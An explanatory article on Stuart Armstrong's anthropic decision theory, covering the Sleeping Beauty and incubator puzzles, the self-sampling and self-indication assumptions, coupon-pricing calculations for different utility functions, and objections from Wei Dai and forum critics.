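# Anthropic decision theory and the decision-relevance of possible worlds

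## What question is anthropic decision theory meant to answer?

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a theory of how an agent should choose when it may have copies, or when the number of people in its position depends on facts it does not know. The standard statement of the theory is Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). "Anthropic" reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists to observe it. Some of these conclusions are trivial, for example that nobody was born on a planet unable to support life and that everybody alive had parents. Given only that you were born, it is harder to say how likely you are to have siblings, or how likely your species is to go on to number in the trillions.

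Philosophers have two main rules for assigning probabilities in anthropic questions, and the rules give different answers. Armstrong's theory tries to find the right choice without first deciding which rule is correct. Most of the debate has centered on one puzzle, which shows why someone might want to do this.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The puzzle reached most philosophers through Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had found similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the usual telling, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed heads, she goes back to sleep and they don't wake her again during the experiment. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again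 on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

The incubator, from Nick Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), is a variant without the drug. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin and then creates either one person in one room or two people in two rooms. The rooms are dark, and everyone the machine creates knows how it works. In Bostrom's version, heads produces two people. Armstrong swaps the outcomes so that heads produces one person and tails produces two identical people, which makes the case parallel to Sleeping Beauty.

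Beauty was around on Sunday, before the toss, with opinions about the coin and a chance to make plans, whereas nobody in the incubator existed until after the toss. This difference between the stories matters later.

### Two answers

An outside observer whose existence doesn't depend on the coin toss assigns probability 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails. Armstrong calls this the non-anthropic probability of a world, meaning the probability assigned by someone who does not update on existing in it. Nobody disputes these probabilities, but people disagree about what Beauty should do with them once she is awake.

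One camp, the halfers, has her leave them alone. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking up is no news. The rule behind this answer is the self-sampling assumption (SSA): keep the non-anthropic probability of each world you could be in, then reason as if drawn at random from the observers of your reference class in that world. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself; for now, take it to be Beauty's wakings in the experiment. Then:

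- P(heads) = 1/2 and P(tails) = 1/2, unchanged from Sunday.
- P(Monday | heads) = 1, since heads brings only one waking.
- P(Monday | tails) = 1/2, since tails brings two and she can't tell them apart.
- P(Monday) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

If somebody now tells Beauty that it is Monday, Bayes' rule raises her credence in heads (her degree of belief in it) to 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. Bostrom accepts this answer in the incubator case as a working assumption. In his version, the man in the first room has a black beard and the extra man, if there is one, has a white beard. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, you should be 2/3 confident that you are alone. The same figure is harder to accept in Sleeping Beauty, because the researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Beauty would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed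 yet will land heads.

Elga's argument for the other answer, 1/3, rests on this point. If Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday must be equally likely for her. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give the coming toss the ordinary 1/2 chance of heads, so heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must be equally likely too. The three situations are therefore equally likely, and since they are the only possibilities, her credence in heads-and-Monday, the only one with heads, should be 1/3.

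The rule that delivers this answer generally is the self-indication assumption (SIA): reason as if drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers in your situation. The derivation is short:

- Heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday each have a non-anthropic probability of 1/2.
- Equal weights over three exclusive situations give 1/3 each.
- P(heads) = 1/3 and P(tails) = 2/3.
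- P(Monday) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and P(heads | Monday) = 1/3 divided by 2/3, which is 1/2.

(Bostrom uses "SIA" more narrowly, for the bare advice to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. What Armstrong and most later writers call SIA is that advice combined with SSA.)

Thirders get the Monday answer right, but they must explain why Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, though she has learned nothing that she did not expect to learn. Elga grants that the change is unusual. He explains that on waking she starts to treat her position in time as relevant to the coin: heads has probability 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and 1/3 is the weighted average. Whether that justifies the change or only redescribes it is still a matter of taste. Armstrong sums up the deadlock by saying that people want a credence of 1/2 on waking, a credence of 1/2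 after hearing that it is Monday, and the ordinary rule for updating, but no assignment of probabilities provides all three.

### The trouble with reference classes

A further difficulty for SSA is that someone has to choose the reference class. Bostrom illustrates this by varying what the incubator would put in the second room. Suppose you know you are a man in the first room. If the other occupant would have been another man, your credence under SSA that the second room is empty should be 2/3, as in the beard example. If it would have been a rock, your credence should be 1/2, because you could never have found yourself being a rock. So what you should believe about the coin depends on whether the second room's possible occupant would have belonged to your reference class, even though you know you are not in that room. Rocks are easy to exclude from the class, but Bostrom admits that chimpanzees,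 Neanderthals and people who have never heard of the experiment are harder cases.

This also affects the Sleeping Beauty problem. In "Observation Selection Theory Applied", a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom counts observer-moments (short stretches of an observer's experience) instead of whole observers, and finds that the puzzle as usually posed has no single answer. If Beauty's reference class holds only the wakings that she can't tell apart, heads gets 1/2. Suppose it also holds her other conscious moments, on Sunday and on Monday afternoon after she has learned the day. Then one moment in three is an uninformed waking if the coin landed heads, and two in four if it landed tails. Weighing 1/3 against 1/2 gives heads a probability of 2/5. If the class instead holds the uninformed wakings and a thousand people who have nothing to do with the experiment, the shares are 1 in 1,001 and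 2 in 1,002. The same rule that gave the halfer's 1/2 then gives heads about 0.334, almost the thirder's 1/3, though only the reference class has changed.

SIA avoids this problem because it gives the same results for any reference class wide enough to include every state the observer might be in. Bostrom still rejects it, on other grounds. Since the dispute between the two rules is unresolved, a person who has to act can reasonably ask how much depends on which rule is right.

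### From a belief to an action

Rather less than one might think. Between a credence and an action stands a decision theory, and there are two traditional ones.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the closed box is already full or empty, and either way taking both leaves you a thousand dollars better off. Critics point out that people who take one box tend to leave richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* records the usual reply, that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality.

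Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about other agents' choices. For example, two prisoners in separate cells must each choose whether to cooperate with the other. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The prisoners are psychological twins and know that they think alike. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too. A causal decision theorist refuses, because her choice can't affect her twin's.

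Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first sketched updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of single acts. In McAllister's formulation (*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011), the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, then follows the best mapping whatever input it receives. Such an agent does not update on any observation, including that it exists. Armstrong presents ADT as the anthropic version of this more general theory.

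Beauty is in nearly the same position as the twins. Any copy of her will reason exactly as she does and will almost certainly reach the same decision. CDT and EDT disagree about whether she may take that into account, and she can't settle the question by reasoning about the coin.

She also has to know what she wants for the others. Armstrong remarks that it isn't obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three, and even less obvious that one stranger created by an incubator would do so for another. As a test case, suppose that each person the incubator creates has one chocolate and may give it up. If someone is in the other room, that person then receives three.

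A woman who cares only about her own chocolates, and who treats the other woman's choice as fixed, keeps her chocolate. Giving it up would leave her with one fewer chocolate in either world, so it makes no difference whether she puts the probability of tails at 1/2 or 2/3.

Now suppose she is just as selfish but treats the other's choice as linked to her own. If she gives and the coin landed tails, the other gives too, so she gives up one chocolate and receives three, a net gain of two. If it landed heads, she loses one chocolate. A halfer therefore expects to gain half a chocolate by giving (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1), and a thirder expects to gain one (2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1), so both give.

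In the final case, she again treats the other woman's choice as fixed, but values the other woman's chocolates as much as her own. In the tails world, she gives up one chocolate and the other woman receives three, so the calculation is the same as before, and both the halfer and the thirder again give.

In each case the halfer and the thirder act alike, while two women with the same credence can act differently. The halfer and the thirder agree here because of the stakes chosen for the example. With other stakes the credence also matters, as it can with the coupon Armstrong uses for his own calculations, which pays out if the coin fell tails, but it never settles the decision alone. Armstrong also notes that an agent who combines SSA with EDT generally makes the same decisions as one who combines SIA with CDT. The first gives the tails world no extra probability but takes herself to be deciding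 for two people, while the second takes herself to be deciding for one but thinks the two-person world twice as likely. An observer could not tell them apart from their behaviour alone.

Identical copies need not want the same things. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". They would go to war with each other despite sharing that creed. Two Beauties who each think "everything to me" have conflicting goals for the same reason.

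### Counting the right answers

Repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle the question about credence, because the result depends on whether we count wakings or trials. Suppose the researchers run it a thousand times and get 500 heads and 500 tails. Beauty then wakes 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. If she guesses tails every time, she is right at two thirds of the 1,500 wakings and in half of the 1,000 trials.

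Scoring her credences instead of her guesses doesn't settle the dispute between thirders and halfers. Let p be her credence in heads, and let her penalty be the square of her error. Adding up the penalties over all wakings gives an expected total of 1/2 × (1 − p)² + 1/2 × 2p², because after tails she makes the same error twice. This is smallest at p = 1/3, the thirder answer. If we instead average the two penalties after tails within the trial, the 2 disappears and the best p is 1/2, the halfer answer. The experiment cannot show whether counting per waking or per trial is right.

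Armstrong argues that this problem also arises for Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and not a frequency. A well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but this has the same ambiguity, since it could mean half of the times she makes the estimate or half of the trials. He doesn't trust intuition here either. We evolved our sense of who "we" will turn out to be without ever being duplicated or taking amnesia drugs, so there is little reason to expect it to be reliable in those cases. He also thinks that the betting arguments known as Dutch books don't decide between SSA and SIA.

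Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases and that one should study the decision directly. He uses only what halfers and thirders already accept: the non-anthropic probabilities, the agent's utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and ordinary decision theory for situations without copies.

This changes the subject to some extent. Elga asked what Beauty ought to believe, and he stresses that his argument for 1/3 does not depend on betting. A reader who thinks there is a fact about what she ought to believe will not find it in Armstrong's paper. But the counting problem is easier to resolve when Beauty has to act. The scorekeeper's decision to count an error after tails once or twice was arbitrary, but Beauty can work out whether to count a chocolate lost after tails once or twice, because that depends on what she cares about and on how many people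 are choosing along with her.

Anthropic decision theory is meant to answer how much each possible world should count when an agent makes a decision. In the incubator case, the two worlds are equally probable to an outsider, but an agent may have good reason to give one more weight in her decision because more of what she cares about depends on her choice there. The same goes for any set of worlds that contain different numbers of people who reason alike.

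## How does anthropic decision theory choose without anthropic probabilities?

In anthropic decision theory, Beauty works out which choice she would want to make at all her wakings, and then makes it. For this she needs to know the ordinary odds of the coin and what she values, but she doesn't need a credence about which waking this is.

Armstrong uses the theory to work out how much Beauty should pay for a bet. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. If it landed tails, she wakes twice and so gets the offer twice.

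### Pricing the coupon

The first case is a Beauty who cares only about some cause, good or bad. Armstrong's examples are hugging orphans and drowning kittens. All her winnings go to the cause, and each extra pound helps it as much as the last. He calls preferences like hers non-indexical because one can state them fully without words such as "I" or "now".

On Sunday she considers the plan of buying at a price of £x whenever she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she buys once and the cause loses x. If it lands tails, she buys twice and the cause gains 1 − x each time. The expected gain is:

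1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive whenever x is below 2/3. At 60p, for example, the cause loses 60p after heads and gains 80p after tails, for an expected gain of 10p. So she wants her later selves to buy at any price below about 67p.

A thirder who considered only the coupon in front of her would pay the same price. But Beauty has kept the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout, and the 2 in her sum is the number of purchases.

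A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, does the same sum and pays the same price, because tails leads to two wakings, each with a gain of 1 − x. A Beauty whose altruism extends only to her copies also buys below £2/3. Armstrong describes one who would rather eat a chocolate bar herself than let Snow White have it, but who doesn't mind which Sleeping Beauty gets it.

An average utilitarian who cares only about her copies pays less. After tails, two copies gain 1 − x each, so the average gain is also 1 − x, and the expected gain is 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), or 1/2 − x. She buys at any price below 50p, as a halfer would.

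Armstrong describes a case in which it makes sense for Beauty to average over her own wakings. In it, Beauty takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once, and values only the memory of eating it. Because of the drug, she has only one such memory a week after the experiment, even if the coin landed tails and she ate twice.

### Adding outsiders

The average utilitarian's price changes if she also cares about people outside the experiment. Suppose there are N of them, whom the bet doesn't affect. After heads, her loss of x is spread over 1 + N people. After tails, a gain of 2(1 − x) is spread over 2 + N. She breaks even when x/(1 + N) equals 2(1 − x)/(2 + N), which gives a price of:

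x = 2(1 + N) / (4 + 3N)

With no outsiders this is 50p. It rises to 57p with one outsider, 65p with ten, and 66.6p with a thousand. The extra copy hardly changes the size of a large population, so the average is taken over almost the same number of people in both worlds, and the two gains after tails count nearly in full.

Armstrong notes the likeness to the reference-class problem for SSA. If an agent using SSA puts Beauty's wakings and N outsiders in her reference class, her credence in tails follows exactly the same formula as the average utilitarian's price. With a thousand outsiders, Bostrom's figure of about 0.334 for heads leaves 0.666 for tails, and the average utilitarian's price is £0.666.

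An SSA user, however, must say which people she could have been as a matter of correct reasoning, and it is hard to see what would settle that. An average utilitarian has to say whose welfare she averages, which may also be difficult but is a question about what she wants. If she averages only over her copies, her price stays at 50p however many strangers there are.

### Three principles

All these sums describe what Beauty would want on Sunday. A sceptic can fairly ask why she should still act on them when she wakes, or why they should apply to people created by the incubator, who did not exist before the experiment. Armstrong's answer rests on three principles.

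*Anthropic diachronic consistency* means that an agent can commit her future selves to a conditional plan, and they will follow it if they can. The plan is conditional because the later self may know more. Before seeing the coin, Beauty can sensibly decide only what to do if it shows heads and what to do if it shows tails.

The argument for the principle is that an agent whose preferences change predictably can be exploited, because someone can sell her a thing today and buy it back tomorrow on terms that are worse for her. Armstrong points out that a similar requirement is implicit in the standard axioms of expected utility, and that David Wallace uses one in his work on probability in quantum mechanics.

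This principle is enough for the original Sleeping Beauty story, provided Beauty isn't selfish towards her other wakings. She then wants the same thing on Sunday and when she wakes, so she keeps the plan she made on Sunday.

Under the principle of irrelevant outside details, agents should decide the same way in two problems that differ only in that one begins with an extra agent. This extra agent disappears before anything else happens and has no effect on what follows. We can therefore add a Sunday Beauty to the incubator story, let her make her plan, and then remove her. The people in the rooms should act as she would have wanted, so non-indexical, total utilitarian and average utilitarian agents pay the same prices as before.

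One can object that this assumes too much, since people who argue about anthropics disagree about this kind of change. Under SSA, for example, adding a conscious Beauty on Sunday can change the reference class and therefore the credence in heads. Armstrong anticipated this objection in the 2011 version of his paper and proposed instead that identical agents with the same preferences should decide as if they were a single agent controlling all their decisions. He thinks this version may be more intuitive, because agents who reason in exactly the same way are, from a certain point of view, the same agent.

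Under the principle of *irrelevant inside details*, agents should decide alike in two situations if both have the same setup and the same possible linked decisions, and each linked decision brings the same utility in both. The setup consists of the possible worlds, their probabilities, the number of agents in each, and the choices those agents face.

Selfish agents need this principle as well as the other two. Two selfish women from the incubator don't want the same thing, so neither has a reason to carry out a plan made for their joint benefit. If the copies buy, a selfish woman gets −x after heads and 1 − x after tails. If they refuse, she gets nothing. An average utilitarian has the same utility as she does in each case, so by the third principle the selfish woman should do what the average utilitarian does and buy below 50p.

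A commenter writing as Manfred found a flaw in the first wording of this principle, in the discussion under Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011). Suppose a second coin splits each world in two. The incubator creates nobody after heads-then-tails, and one person after each of the other three results. There are still three possible people, one after heads and two after tails, and each faces the same payoffs as before. But each would now live alone, so averaging has no effect, and an average utilitarian would pay up to £2/3. The decision changed although everything the principle mentioned stayed the same. Armstrong responded by adding the condition about the setup, which requires the same worlds with the same number of people in each.

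A causal decision theorist's deeper objection is to the restriction to linked decisions. She regards the other woman's choice as fixed, so she must also consider the outcome in which one of them buys and the other doesn't. Including this outcome changes the most that an average utilitarian will pay, but not the most that a selfish woman will pay, although the principle treats the two alike. Suppose both assign heads and tails a probability of 1/2 and hold the other woman's choice fixed. The selfish woman's calculation is unchanged, and she pays up to 50p. For the average utilitarian, her own purchase after tails adds only half of 1 − x to the average. Her expected gain is 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x)/2, which is positive only if x is below 1/3.

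Armstrong replies that the extra outcome can't occur. He suggests thinking of the agents as computer programs. Identical deterministic programs produce identical outputs from identical inputs, so each agent can correctly assume that its copy will make the same choice, and can leave the case in which one buys and the other refuses out of its calculation.

This probably won't persuade many causal decision theorists, who already accept that the copies will choose alike and deny only that one choice causes the other. Anyone who wants to keep causal decision theory should therefore reject the third principle. The first principle would still support the prices for unselfish agents in the original story.

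### Two kinds of selfishness

In 2011 Armstrong concluded that every selfish agent should pay the same price for a bet as an average utilitarian. Wei Dai, who had first sketched updateless decision theory, used two cases to question this conclusion.

In the first, someone tells a selfish woman from the incubator that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong answered that the most she would pay depends on when she decides. Before she knows her room, she reasons that after tails she has only a 50% chance of being the woman who pays. If the ticket's price is x dollars, she adds (1 − x) for heads and −x/2 for tails, so she would commit herself to buying below 67 cents. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she is certain to pay after tails. The sum becomes (1 − x) − x, and she buys only below 50 cents.

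Learning the room number has changed what she wants as well as what she knows. Earlier she cared about whichever of the two women she might turn out to be, and now she cares about only one of them. Keeping her commitment means acting against her present wishes, but breaking it leaves her open to exploitation.

Dai's other case involves no copies. Experimenters pull 100 people off the street and toss a coin. They tell 99 of them the true result and tell the remaining person the opposite. If you hear "heads", how much should you pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads? Most people would say up to 99 cents. Dai argued that Armstrong's rule gives 50 cents if a selfish agent averages only over the people she might be, here those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, their average gain is 1 − x in the heads world and −x in the tails world. These averages don't depend on how many people heard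 "heads", which is 99 in the heads world and one in the tails world.

Armstrong replied that the average should cover all 100 people. In the heads world 99 of them gain 1 − x, and in the tails world one of them loses x, so buying pays at any price below 99 cents. He added that an agent who restricts the average must take into account that hearing "heads" is much more likely in the heads world. The public exchange ended there, with Dai fairly confident that the rule was not the right account of selfishness. In *Where do selfish values come from?* Dai raised the more basic puzzle of how people come to care about themselves in particular, when nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. His tentative explanation is that people are not updateless, and that their values change as they learn who they are.

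By 2017 Armstrong had distinguished two kinds of selfishness. A psychologically selfish agent values whichever single copy exists. If the machine had built a different body with the same mind, she would have been that person and cared about that person. A physically selfish agent values one particular body and neither gains nor loses anything in a world where that body doesn't exist.

The difference shows up when there are two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After tails the machine creates both. After heads it creates only one, with equal chances for each. Sleeping Beauty considers buying the coupon at a price of £x, and knows that anyone else in her position will do the same:

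| World | Non-anthropic probability | Sleeping Beauty, psychologically selfish | Sleeping Beauty, physically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | 0 |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected gain | | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 |
| Buys below | | £1/2 | £2/3 |

The two columns differ only in the second row. If Snow White is the one who exists, a psychologically selfish agent counts the lost money as her own, but a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty doesn't. This removes half of the possible loss after heads without changing the gain after tails, so she can afford to pay more.

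A physically selfish agent's expected gain is half the total utilitarian's at every price, so the two have the same cut-off. Sleeping Beauty's body is certain to exist after tails but has only an even chance of existing after heads, so an outsider who learned that this particular body exists would lower the probability of heads to 1/3. The physically selfish agent reaches the thirder's price because she cares only about worlds in which that body exists.

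So "selfish" is too vague to determine a price. The split also leaves part of Dai's question unanswered, because a psychologically selfish woman who learns her room number still narrows her concern from two possible people to one.

### Linked decisions

The copies so far have been identical, so they would obviously choose alike. To go beyond this case, Armstrong needs to define a link between decisions.

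Armstrong's 2011 definition says that two agents' decisions are linked if both agents can prove that they will decide alike, even after taking into account that they know about the link. This requires more than making the same choice. Beauty and a random man in the street would both pick up a £20 note, but if Beauty left it lying there, he would still take it, while an identical copy of her facing the same note would leave it too.

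The last clause rules out assuming that two decisions will match when acting on that assumption may make them differ. Suppose that two programs are identical except that one contains an extra line: "if the other program is identical to me, assume that we will give the same output". Without the line, their outputs would match, but acting on it may lead the program that has it to a different decision. If both programs contain the line, both can act on it and the assumption remains true.

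In the 2011 version of ADT, an agent finds all the decisions linked in this sense with her own, then maximises expected utility as if she controlled all of them at once, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. She may still revise those probabilities on ordinary evidence by Bayes' rule.

The set of linked decisions in ADT is something like a reference class. An ADT agent finds this set by working out who will decide as she does, whereas an SSA user has to choose her reference class before she can calculate anything.

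The 2017 paper loosens the definition of a linking to any restriction on the combinations of decisions that several agents could make. The restriction could be "we both buy or we both refuse", but it could also be "exactly one of us buys", so linked agents no longer have to do the same thing. The paper also replaces proof with belief, calling a linking self-confirming if it becomes true when the agents believe it. An ADT agent is one who would adopt a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and would then maximise expected utility given that linking, again using non-anthropic probabilities.

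If the twin prisoners both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, and their belief proves true. If each instead takes the other's choice as fixed, both refuse to cooperate, and that pattern is also self-confirming. Armstrong therefore treats causal decision theory as supplying one self-confirming linking among several. He argues against it because, in many situations, another linking is strictly better for every agent.

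### Agents who differ by five pence

The looser definition lets ADT cover agents who are not quite identical. Suppose the people from the incubator all support the same cause, but some value the coupon at 5p more than its face value. Armstrong gives two cut-offs for this case, £2/3 and £2/3 plus 5p. He doesn't derive them, but they follow if the extra 5p applies to every coupon bought, however the coin landed. A coupon priced at x then effectively costs x − 5p for a woman who values it at the extra 5p.

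If a coupon costs 60p and the women don't believe their decisions are linked, each counts only her own coupon. A woman without the extra valuation expects to lose 10p (half of −60p plus half of 40p), a woman with it expects to lose 5p, and both refuse. If they believe they will decide alike, each counts two coupons after tails. The woman without the extra valuation then expects to gain 10p, and the woman with it expects to gain 17.5p. Both therefore buy, which makes their belief in the link true.

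At 75p, both kinds of women refuse if they believe in the link, which is therefore self-confirming again. One kind expects to lose 12.5p by accepting, and the other expects to lose 5p.

At a price of 70p, the assumption that women with different valuations decide alike fails. A woman without the extra valuation expects to lose 5p even if she counts both coupons, while a woman with it expects to gain 2.5p. So even if both believed that they would decide alike, the woman with the extra valuation would buy and the other would refuse.

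The 2011 version has a similar example with the sign reversed, in which one agent dislikes trading and suffers a single 5p penalty if she buys. The link between their decisions holds at a price of 60p, because the two agents expect gains of 10p and 5p. It fails at 66p, because one expects to gain 1p and the other to lose 4p. Both then refuse, although if they had assumed they would choose alike, one would have bought and the other refused.

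Armstrong would like to extend the result to prices between the two cut-offs, but he explains that this is hard. At those prices, "We will decide alike" is true only with a certain probability, because it depends on whether the women's valuations match. The women could link their decisions in other ways, but those with the extra valuation prefer different linkings from those without it. It is also unclear whether they should choose a linking before or after they learn their own valuations, and the same question of timing caused the trouble in Dai's case of the woman in Room 1.

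### Who gets the gains?

A difference of 5p already creates a small conflict of interest, and larger differences create larger conflicts. Suppose Anna and Ben each get nothing if they act separately. One linking would give Anna £3 and Ben £1, and another would give Anna £1 and Ben £3. Either linking would come true if both believed in it, and either would leave both better off than no linking. But Anna prefers the first and Ben prefers the second, and the instruction to adopt a self-confirming linking doesn't determine which one to adopt.

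Agents with different goals would have to agree on how to divide the gains before they could act as linked agents. Armstrong leaves this negotiation out of the theory, so he doesn't claim that such agents, if rational, ought to follow this part of ADT. Identical agents with shared goals don't have this problem, because the best linked decision for one is the best for all.

The gap extends beyond Armstrong's work. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory for anthropic problems, concedes that people in the field only have an idea how to solve very symmetric games. This limits the use of anthropic decision theory outside thought experiments. Real agents who reason alike usually want different things, and the theory gives them a firm answer only when those differences don't change which joint decision is best.

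An agent may separately be uncertain whether a link exists, because in practice nobody can prove that a broadly similar person will choose as she does. The 2011 version suggests treating the link's existence as one more uncertain fact and assigning it a probability, but doesn't work out the details.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

In ADT and related theories, an agent chooses as though she were determining the output of her reasoning wherever it occurs. In functional decision theory, for example, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that every system computing that function will produce the same one. Armstrong regards ADT as the anthropic case of both functional and updateless decision theory.

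Updateless decision theory is broader in scope than ADT, because its agents plan in advance for every kind of decision, while Armstrong needs such planning only where agents may have copies or may not have existed. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* motivates the theory by dynamic inconsistency, the problem of having desires that conflict over time, and Armstrong's first principle deals with the same problem. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, the post announcing his paper, he calls ADT a piece of updateless decision theory that can be justified with generally fewer and more natural assumptions.

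A commenter on that post divided the wider project into four levels of difficulty. At the first, an agent doesn't know which of several known positions it occupies, and one can solve the problem by rewriting it as a single-player game with imperfect information. The commenter put Armstrong's work at this level. At the second, the agent must first find its copies in the world, and at the third, it lacks the computing power to do so exactly. The fourth involves bargaining and blackmail between powerful agents. The commenter considered only the first two levels solved, which is consistent with the limits of Armstrong's own claims.

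In the 2011 version, Armstrong also counts binding commitments as decisions, a feature borrowed from related decision theories. Suppose a starving hitchhiker promises to pay a driver for a lift into town. Both are selfish, and the driver can see that the hitchhiker will have no reason to pay after arriving, so the driver leaves him there. An ADT agent in the hitchhiker's place can bind itself to pay, and so get the lift.

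### Does the theory have a free parameter?

After Armstrong's paper appeared, a critic on the LessWrong forum argued that the theory doesn't really maximise expected utility. An ordinary agent multiplies the probability of being each person by what that person gets. An ADT agent instead multiplies the probability of each world by some combination of what the people in it get, such as the sum or the average. The critic saw no reason why the two methods should agree, and gave a pair of cases in which they seemed to disagree.

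In both cases, there is one person if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and anyone who correctly bets on tails wins a candy bar. In the first case, you have a 1/3 probability of being each of the three possible people. In the second, you have a 1/2 probability of being the person in the heads world and a 1/4 probability of being each person in the tails world. An ordinary selfish agent should trade up to 2/3 of a candy bar for the bet in the first case and up to 1/2 in the second. According to the critic, a selfish ADT agent would trade up to 1/2 in both, because the number of people and the odds of the coin are the same.

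Armstrong answered that ADT would also give 2/3 and 1/2. He had assumed that the critic was using SSA and had worked back from that to the coin's odds. An SSA user who gives each person 1/3 must think the coin favours tails by two to one. The critic said this proved the point, because Armstrong had a free parameter, the choice of which case to treat as normal, and had set it after seeing the right answers.

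Armstrong replied that the critic had not fully specified the problem. Anthropic probabilities are ambiguous unless one says which rule produced them. Under SSA the coin is biased in the first case and fair in the second. Under SIA it is fair in the first and favours heads by two to one in the second. No single rule gives both sets of probabilities with a fair coin. Once somebody states the coin's odds, the number of people in each world and what those people value, the ADT agent has nothing left to adjust.

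This answers the objection as the critic made it. The two cases seemed to share all their non-anthropic facts only because the critic changed the anthropic probabilities independently of those facts, which neither SSA nor SIA allows. Someone who thinks there are correct anthropic probabilities that neither rule captures could still press the objection, but would have to explain where those probabilities come from.

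The choice depends heavily on what the agent values. The same coupon is worth 50p or 67p to Beauty depending on whether she adds or averages welfare, whom she includes in the average, and whether she is attached to a mind or a body. Armstrong replied to a critic that these are real differences in what people want, and that an altruist's utility function includes other people's happiness. But few people have ever had to decide whether they would add or average the welfare of their own duplicates, and someone with no settled view on that won't get a definite price from the theory.

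## Can anthropic credences with a standard decision theory do the same work?

In the standard cases, anthropic credences with a standard decision theory can lead to the same decisions as ADT. A thirder who uses CDT pays the same price for the coupon as an ADT agent who adds up her copies' gains. She can also say how likely it is that the coin landed tails, which Armstrong declines to do. But each decision theory needs a particular rule for credences, and an agent who uses the wrong rule loses money.

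### Four pairings

Suppose again that Beauty is offered the coupon for £x, and that she gives her winnings to a cause, so every purchase counts. Her credence in tails is 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA. Under CDT she counts only the coupon she is buying now, because she can't affect what she does on the other day. Under EDT she counts two coupons if the coin landed tails, because buying now is very strong evidence that she buys on the other day too.

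| Pairing | Probability of tails | Coupons counted after tails | Expected gain | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 − x | 50p |
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 − x | 67p |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 | 2 | 1 − 3x/2 | 67p |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 − 5x/3 | 80p |

CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA agree, as Armstrong noted, and both give the ADT price.

An evidential thirder counts the second waking after tails twice, once when she judges tails twice as likely as heads and again when she doubles the payoff after tails. Tails therefore gets four times the weight of heads in her calculation, instead of twice. At 75p she buys, expecting to gain about 8p (2/3 × 50p − 1/3 × 75p). On Sunday she would have expected the same purchases to lose 12.5p. A causal halfer doesn't count the second waking at all. She refuses to buy at 60p, although on Sunday she would have expected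 to gain 10p by buying at every waking.

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer also match ADT if Beauty averages over her copies, since both then pay at most 50p. But they disagree if the copies are selfish. In the incubator case, a selfish woman who uses CDT with SIA pays up to 67p. One who uses EDT with SSA pays up to 50p, because the other woman's coupon brings her nothing. These are the prices that Armstrong gives for physically selfish and psychologically selfish agents, respectively. So the choice of pairing settles a question that he treats as one about the agent's preferences.

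### Bets that lose whatever happens

Philosophers often test pairings of anthropic credences and decision theories with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose her money. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) uses Dutch books and rules for scoring the accuracy of credences to argue that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

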